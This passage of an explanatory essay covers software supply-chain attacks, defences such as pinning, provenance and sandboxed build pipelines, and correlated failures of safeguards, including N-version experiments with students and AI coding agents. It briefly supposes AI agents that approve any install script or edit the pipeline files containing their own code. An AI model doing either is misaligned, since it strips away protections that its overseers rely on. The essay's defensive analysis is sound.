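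ChainDrop spread through install scripts only four weeks after npm's change, presumably because many machines still had an older version of npm. Turning scripts off also doesn't help once the package's own code runs, for example in a test. Some packages don't work without their install scripts, so developers have to approve exceptions. An AI agent that approves whatever makes the installation succeed would undo the protection.

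A team can also pin its dependencies by fixing the exact version of each one, including indirect dependencies. A new malicious release then can't enter the project automatically, though pinning doesn't help if the chosen version is already infected. The team can also wait before updating to a new release. GitHub made its update tool, Dependabot, hold back ordinary new releases for three days, and pnpm now waits 24 hours. npm withdrew the malicious keyv release after about 100 minutes, so either delay would have avoided it. The 24-hour delay would also have protected Trigger.dev's engineer.

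Like EmDash's delay for new plugin releases, this relies on other people to examine the release in the meantime. GitHub scans every version published on npm, finds malicious code in hundreds of new packages a day, and has a person confirm each finding before acting. Dependabot proposes security fixes without delay, because holding them back would leave known flaws unpatched.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use what they steal. A week after the November attack, over 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked. GitHub had announced a seven-day limit for such tokens in September. If that limit had been in force, every token stolen on the first day would have expired by then. But a seven-day limit is too long to stop a worm that infects hundreds of packages in an afternoon.

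"Trusted publishing" goes further by removing the stored token. The build server proves its identity to the registry for each release and receives a credential that soon expires. This leaves no token to steal from a file, but malware on the build server can still take the credential while the job runs. An attacker who controls the project can also start a release, as ChainDrop's attacker did with keyv. GitHub now also offers staged publishing, which holds a release until a person approves it with a second login step. This would have been a serious obstacle for an attacker who had taken over only the GitHub account.

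### What a signed build record proves

A build service can also sign a record of where a package came from, often called provenance. The record lists the project, the source code version and the automated process that built the package. Anyone can check that the signature is valid and that the package hasn't changed since.

Build records help against an attacker who uploads a package directly. In March 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular library for web requests. Those versions had no build record, which Likhith calls the clearest sign that something was wrong.

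In May, attackers got into the build system of TanStack, a family of tools for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious package versions in six minutes. All had valid build records. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* describes this as the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid build records. The attackers had planted files in storage that different build jobs shared, according to GitLab, so reading the project's source code would not necessarily have revealed the malware.

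The first 11 ChainDrop packages also had valid records. The records correctly stated that the projects' own processes had built the packages from the named source code, but the attacker had added that code. Likhith writes that a record "cannot prove the commit was authorized" (a commit is a saved change to the code).

Authorisation wouldn't make the code safe either. If a maintainer approves an AI-written change without noticing that it sends customer records to a stranger, the build service will sign an accurate record of that change. The record is most useful when somebody has reviewed the source, because it connects the code they read to the package people install, but the build process must also be uncompromised.

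### Containing the whole pipeline

A supporter of lighter review could reply that a team can sandbox every stage, not only production. This is a good idea, but putting the existing steps into containers isn't enough. Wiz estimated that only 23% of the November infections were on developers' machines. Most of the infected build servers were already running their jobs in containers. The worm could steal credentials without escaping the containers because the credentials were inside them.

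The team has to keep credentials away from code it doesn't trust. For the invoicing plugin, it could divide the work into a build job and a publishing job. The build job installs the dependencies, runs the tests and produces the finished file. It has no credentials and can contact only a copy of the registry. The publishing job has the credentials, but it only signs and uploads the file and runs no code from the plugin or its dependencies. The developer's AI agent would work in a similar container, without access to the developer's own accounts.

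If a worm arrives in a date library, it runs in the build job, finds no tokens and has nowhere to send data. This only works if the network rule is narrow. Shai-Hulud posted stolen data on GitHub, and ChainDrop could do so when its own server was unavailable, so a rule that permits all of GitHub would let the data out. EmDash's list of permitted hosts has the same weakness with Slack. GitHub is developing a network firewall for build jobs, but the preview only records traffic and doesn't yet block it.

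This arrangement protects the credentials but not the plugin. The infected date library can still alter the finished file. The publishing job would sign that file correctly, and production would run it in its sandbox with access to customer records and email.

Someone therefore still has to review each new dependency and version change, checking that the package is the one the team meant to use, that its publisher is credible, and that any install script is necessary. A few direct dependencies can bring in hundreds of indirect ones, far too many for a small team to read, so the team has to rely on pinning, waiting periods and scanners for most of them. The plugin's own use of customer data still needs review.

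The files that control the pipeline need the closest review. They include the build instructions, the list of approved scripts, the network rules, and the settings that editors and AI agents load automatically. ChainDrop's attacker edited keyv's release rules so that npm would offer the malicious version by default. An AI agent that can change such files without approval can also remove the containment around its own code.

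## The 27-version experiment and safeguards that fail together

Every safeguard between the invoicing plugin and production has gaps. Reviewers miss flaws, code can escape a sandbox, and a pinned package may already be infected. The usual answer is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one failure does not by itself cause harm. A second safeguard adds less protection the more often it fails at the same time as the first.

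Suppose review and a sandbox each fail to stop 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, so that one failing makes the other no more likely to fail, both fail in 1% of 1% of attacks, or 0.01%. Real safeguards may be correlated. A correlation of 0 means no such link, and a correlation of 1 means the two always fail together. If each fails with probability *p* and the correlation is *r*, the chance that both fail is:

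*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.01 and *r* at 0.1, that comes to 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about 0.11%. This seemingly weak correlation makes joint failure about eleven times as common as it would be if the safeguards failed independently. It also reduces the benefit of improving them. Halving both failure rates would divide the independent figure by four, but would only roughly halve the correlated one.

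Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats two or more safeguards at once. The classic experiment on how often this happens in software is forty years old.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so with three versions, a mistake does harm only if two fail on the same input. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. The predicted gains in reliability assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

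*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, using many geometric checks, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

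Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Some joint failures would happen by chance even if the programs failed independently. If *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ are the programs' failure rates, the chance that none fails on a given input is *P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇). *P*₁, the chance that exactly one fails, is the sum of the probabilities of the 27 ways that can happen. The chance that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates this as 127 joint failures in a million inputs. The actual number was about ten times the prediction, and about 100 standard deviations above it by Knight and Leveson's own test.

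About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line. This omission made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. The researchers didn't think the specification caused either mistake. Attending the same university doesn't explain the mistakes either, because the common faults they had analysed all appeared at both universities. They suggested, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

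### The dispute with UCLA

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They argued that it used classroom programmers and a casual development process, that its testing was inadequate and that the programming problem was too small. In a later UCLA project with six programs, the team removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

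In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, against 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been harder. They also pointed out that the critics had counted only identical faults, although quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input and so defeat a vote. The UCLA project had not reported a test of independence. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did report one, and it rejected independence too.

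The NASA result is hard to dismiss, and it leaves critics with the much weaker objection that the programmers were students, not professionals. Knight and Leveson had already limited their conclusion to the one problem they used, and they never said that voting was useless. In their data, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a vote among three failed on about 40. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed on about 1. Voting therefore removed most of the failures, but a calculation that assumed independence would have understated the remaining failure rate by a factor of about 40.

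Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

### AI agents make the same mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs that followed. The researchers found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

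Geometry errors again caused many of the failures. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Switching to a different agent system did not reliably prevent shared failures. The researchers could calculate a correlation for 158 pairs of programs from different systems, and in 87 of those pairs it was 1, meaning that the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

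Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst cases improved most, from 10,469 failures for the worst single program to 419 for the worst group of three. Voting corrects a mistake that only one program makes, but when two of the three make the same mistake, the group gives the wrong answer.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was 24%. The failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which attackers are also likely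 to try.

Correlated errors also occur outside code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. When wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that still holds, better models will make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. The study covers older models answering exam questions, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to code review.

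Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, a test that bears directly on review. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially related ones, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

### A model reviewing its own code

Reviewing is a different task from writing, so a model may spot a mistake that it has just made. *Broken by Default* (2026) describes a test with 89 pieces of AI-written code that a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable. When asked to review the security of their own code, the models recognised 78.7% of the pieces as vulnerable. This is much better than the voting experiments might suggest, but every piece was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

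*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the reviewer's skill mattered more than whether the reviewer was a different model from the one that wrote the code. In the study, one model wrote solutions to 116 contest problems, and a reviewer corrected them without running them.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
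| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired three of its own programs and broke three others. GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably but made Claude's worse. A team that adds a second model only because it is different can therefore get worse code, at least if the reviewer may rewrite it.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers some support for having different models review the same material. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of 150 planted errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. I would not base a policy on this result. Two reviews by the other model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so that model's greater ability may explain the gain. Only a third of the material was code, and Song couldn't check the records of the same-model reviews against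 the original output.

Some mistakes get past every model because nothing in the code reveals them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on programs that broke industry conventions, such as an insurance calculation that always divides by 365 days when the contract requires the actual number. Detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on how obscure the rule was, and models from three different families showed the same pattern. The reviewers had no such trouble with textbook bugs. If neither model knows the rule, adding a second reviewer from another company helps little, but a written specification that states the rule would help both.

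### How much review catches

Human reviewers often miss vulnerabilities when nobody tells them what to look for. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which developers often missed a well-known vulnerability that was easy to detect, though many found it once they were told one was there. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested 150 participants, most of them experienced developers. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find the vulnerability. Adding a checklist made no significant further difference, even when it was relevant to the flaw.

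The best AI reviewers now find most ordinary bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Its predecessor from five months earlier did so in 47.7%. Scores fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where reviewers more often need to know how the rest of the project works.

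Within that average, the AI caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before accepting the change, and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. Bugs that people miss are therefore somewhat harder for the AI too, so the two kinds of reviewer do not fail independently, although the AI still caught most of the bugs that people had missed.

AI reviewers do worse on code that has already passed another check. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 55 faulty changes that had passed a project's tests. Every combination of model and setting accepted at least 45% of them, and the worst accepted 78%. The poor result has some credibility because Shen's company makes a tool that relies on this kind of review. But in 32 of the 55 cases, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the change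 got wrong, so the true miss rate could be lower.

A reviewer can also catch nearly every fault by rejecting a lot of correct work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), eleven of twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs in a hardware benchmark, but the same models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. At the upper end of that range, people will soon stop reading the warnings.

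A person and an AI reviewing together don't necessarily catch everything each would catch alone, either. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The experts found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to the places it had already looked.

### Changes that nobody reads

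All these figures depend on somebody carrying out the review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often that happens in open-source AI research projects on GitHub. About 80% of changes made without AI got a formal review from a second person. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, though the gap vanished once the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate dropped below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on all kinds of changes, which suggests they were paying less attention.

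*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites a similar trend reported by Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. Faros tracked 22,000 developers and found that changes accepted with no review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani warns that the company has a commercial interest in the result. The figure is also a relative increase, so readers can't tell what share of changes went unreviewed without knowing the starting level.

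Suppose review removes half the flaws in the changes it covers, and flaws are spread evenly across changes. Reviewing 80% of changes then removes 40% of all flaws, while reviewing 30% removes only 15%.

### Twenty flaws and a sandbox

This example uses invented numbers to show when each safeguard matters. An AI-written component has twenty flaws, and review would remove ten. Attackers have a 5% chance of exploiting each remaining flaw each year. A takeover of the host machine costs the company $5 million, including the loss from the component's own data. With a sandbox, 1% of exploits escape to the host, and the other 99% reach only the data inside. A real team would have to guess that 1%, because it can't be calculated from counts of published escapes.

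With review alone, the company expects half an exploit a year (10 × 5%). Each exploit costs $5 million, so the expected loss is $2.5 million a year.

It expects one exploit a year with the sandbox alone. If the data inside is worth $50,000, the expected cost of that exploit is 99% of $50,000 plus 1% of $5 million, or about $100,000. Review would halve the number of exploits and therefore the expected yearly cost.

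| Safeguards | Contained data worth $50,000 | Contained data worth $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Review alone | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Sandbox alone | About $100,000 | $2.03 million |
| Both | About $50,000 | $1.015 million |

In the first case the sandbox prevents nearly all the loss, and adding review saves about $50,000 a year. On these numbers, the company is better off without review if it costs more than that. In the second case the same review, of the same code in the same sandbox, saves more than a million dollars, because the attacker has less reason to leave the sandbox, even though it is as strong as before.

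The table assumes that exploits of the flaws reviewers miss are no more likely to escape the sandbox than exploits of the flaws they catch. Suppose instead that exploits of the ten flaws review would miss escape 10% of the time, perhaps because flaws that get past reviewers and flaws that get past the sandbox are both subtle. With $50,000 of data inside the sandbox, the expected loss is $322,250 with the sandbox alone and $272,500 with the sandbox and review. Review still saves about $50,000, but that is now 15% of the sandbox-only loss instead of half, because the flaws it removes are ones the sandbox was already containing.

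Skipped reviews also reduce the savings. If people review only 30% of the code, 17 flaws remain, and the loss with $2 million of data is about $1.73 million instead of $1.015 million.

### Rasmussen's fallacy

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, wrote in the 1980s of the "fallacy" of defence in depth. People notice when a system's only safeguard breaks, because something goes wrong. But if there are other safeguards to compensate, the fault can go unnoticed for months, until they fail too. Rasmussen argued that finding such hidden faults sooner could improve safety more than making them rarer.

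If a sandbox rule breaks once in a year and someone notices within a day, the rule is missing for 0.3% of the year. If nobody notices for six months, it is missing for half the year, although it broke just as often. An estimate that the sandbox stops 99% of attacks would be badly wrong for those six months.

Docker's sandbox product had a fault of this sort when it lost the network restriction after a restart, because the contained programs would have kept working normally. Rasmussen later added that pressure to save money makes the decay worse. Each group can skimp on its own layer without visible harm, but whether that is safe depends on where other groups have skimped, which it can't see.

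### Three misuses

Knight and Leveson describe how advocates of N-version programming proposed to simplify testing by running two programs on huge numbers of inputs and assuming that the answers were right whenever they agreed. The advocates also argued that each program could be less reliable than usual, because a vote would catch its errors in service. Both arguments depend on the programs making different mistakes. A mistake they shared would go undetected in both the test and the vote. A team similarly counts one safeguard twice if it cites a sandbox as its reason both for not reading the code and for leaving known flaws in it unfixed, since a single escape would defeat both arguments.

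**Relying on another team's layer.** Two teams can each rely on the other's safeguard, and with the qmail flaws of 2005, at least one did. Bernstein left the flaws unfixed because he counted on a memory limit, which the people who packaged qmail didn't set for the delivery program. Whether the packagers were relying on qmail's reputation in turn is unknown. Lovable similarly holds that customers must protect their own data, but a customer may have chosen Lovable precisely to avoid such work.

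When one model writes the code, its tests and its sandbox policy, the same mistake can appear in all three. Suppose an AI wrongly assumes that the invoicing plugin may send an invoice to any address in the request. It writes code that does so, a test that confirms the email went to that address, and a policy that permits email to anyone. The test passes, the sandbox allows the email, and a stranger can get a customer's invoice. No published incident appears to involve a mistake shared by all three, although AI agents probably wrote much of EmDash's plugin boundary as well as the program behind it. Fowler reports that even when AI-written tests run and pass, they are worse at detecting faults than tests written by people. Osmani warns of the same problem in review, where related models write, check and judge the code and agree confidently in the same places.

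### The case for a second layer

A second safeguard still helps when its failures are correlated with the first's. At a correlation of 0.1, two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time fail together 0.11% of the time, about a ninth as often as one alone. Voting helped in both the 1986 and 2026 experiments, although both rejected the assumption that failures were independent. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 proposed changes and found that 93.4% of the flagged places were flagged by only one tool. Some of those flags were surely false alarms, which also rarely coincide, but it would be strange if all of them were.

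There is more reason to expect independent failures from a review and a sandbox than from two reviewers. A reviewer fails by misunderstanding the code, while a sandbox usually fails because of a kernel bug or a bad setting, neither of which depends on how hard the code is to read. The experiments above compared programs with programs and reviewers with reviewers, so none of them measured how often a review and a sandbox fail together. The correlation probably depends on the flaw. It may be close to zero for a memory error in an image decoder, but it could be high for a missing access check, because the requirement that the reviewer never heard of is also missing from the sandbox's rules. At a correlation of 0.5, the second safeguard would cut the failure rate only from 1% to about 0.5%.
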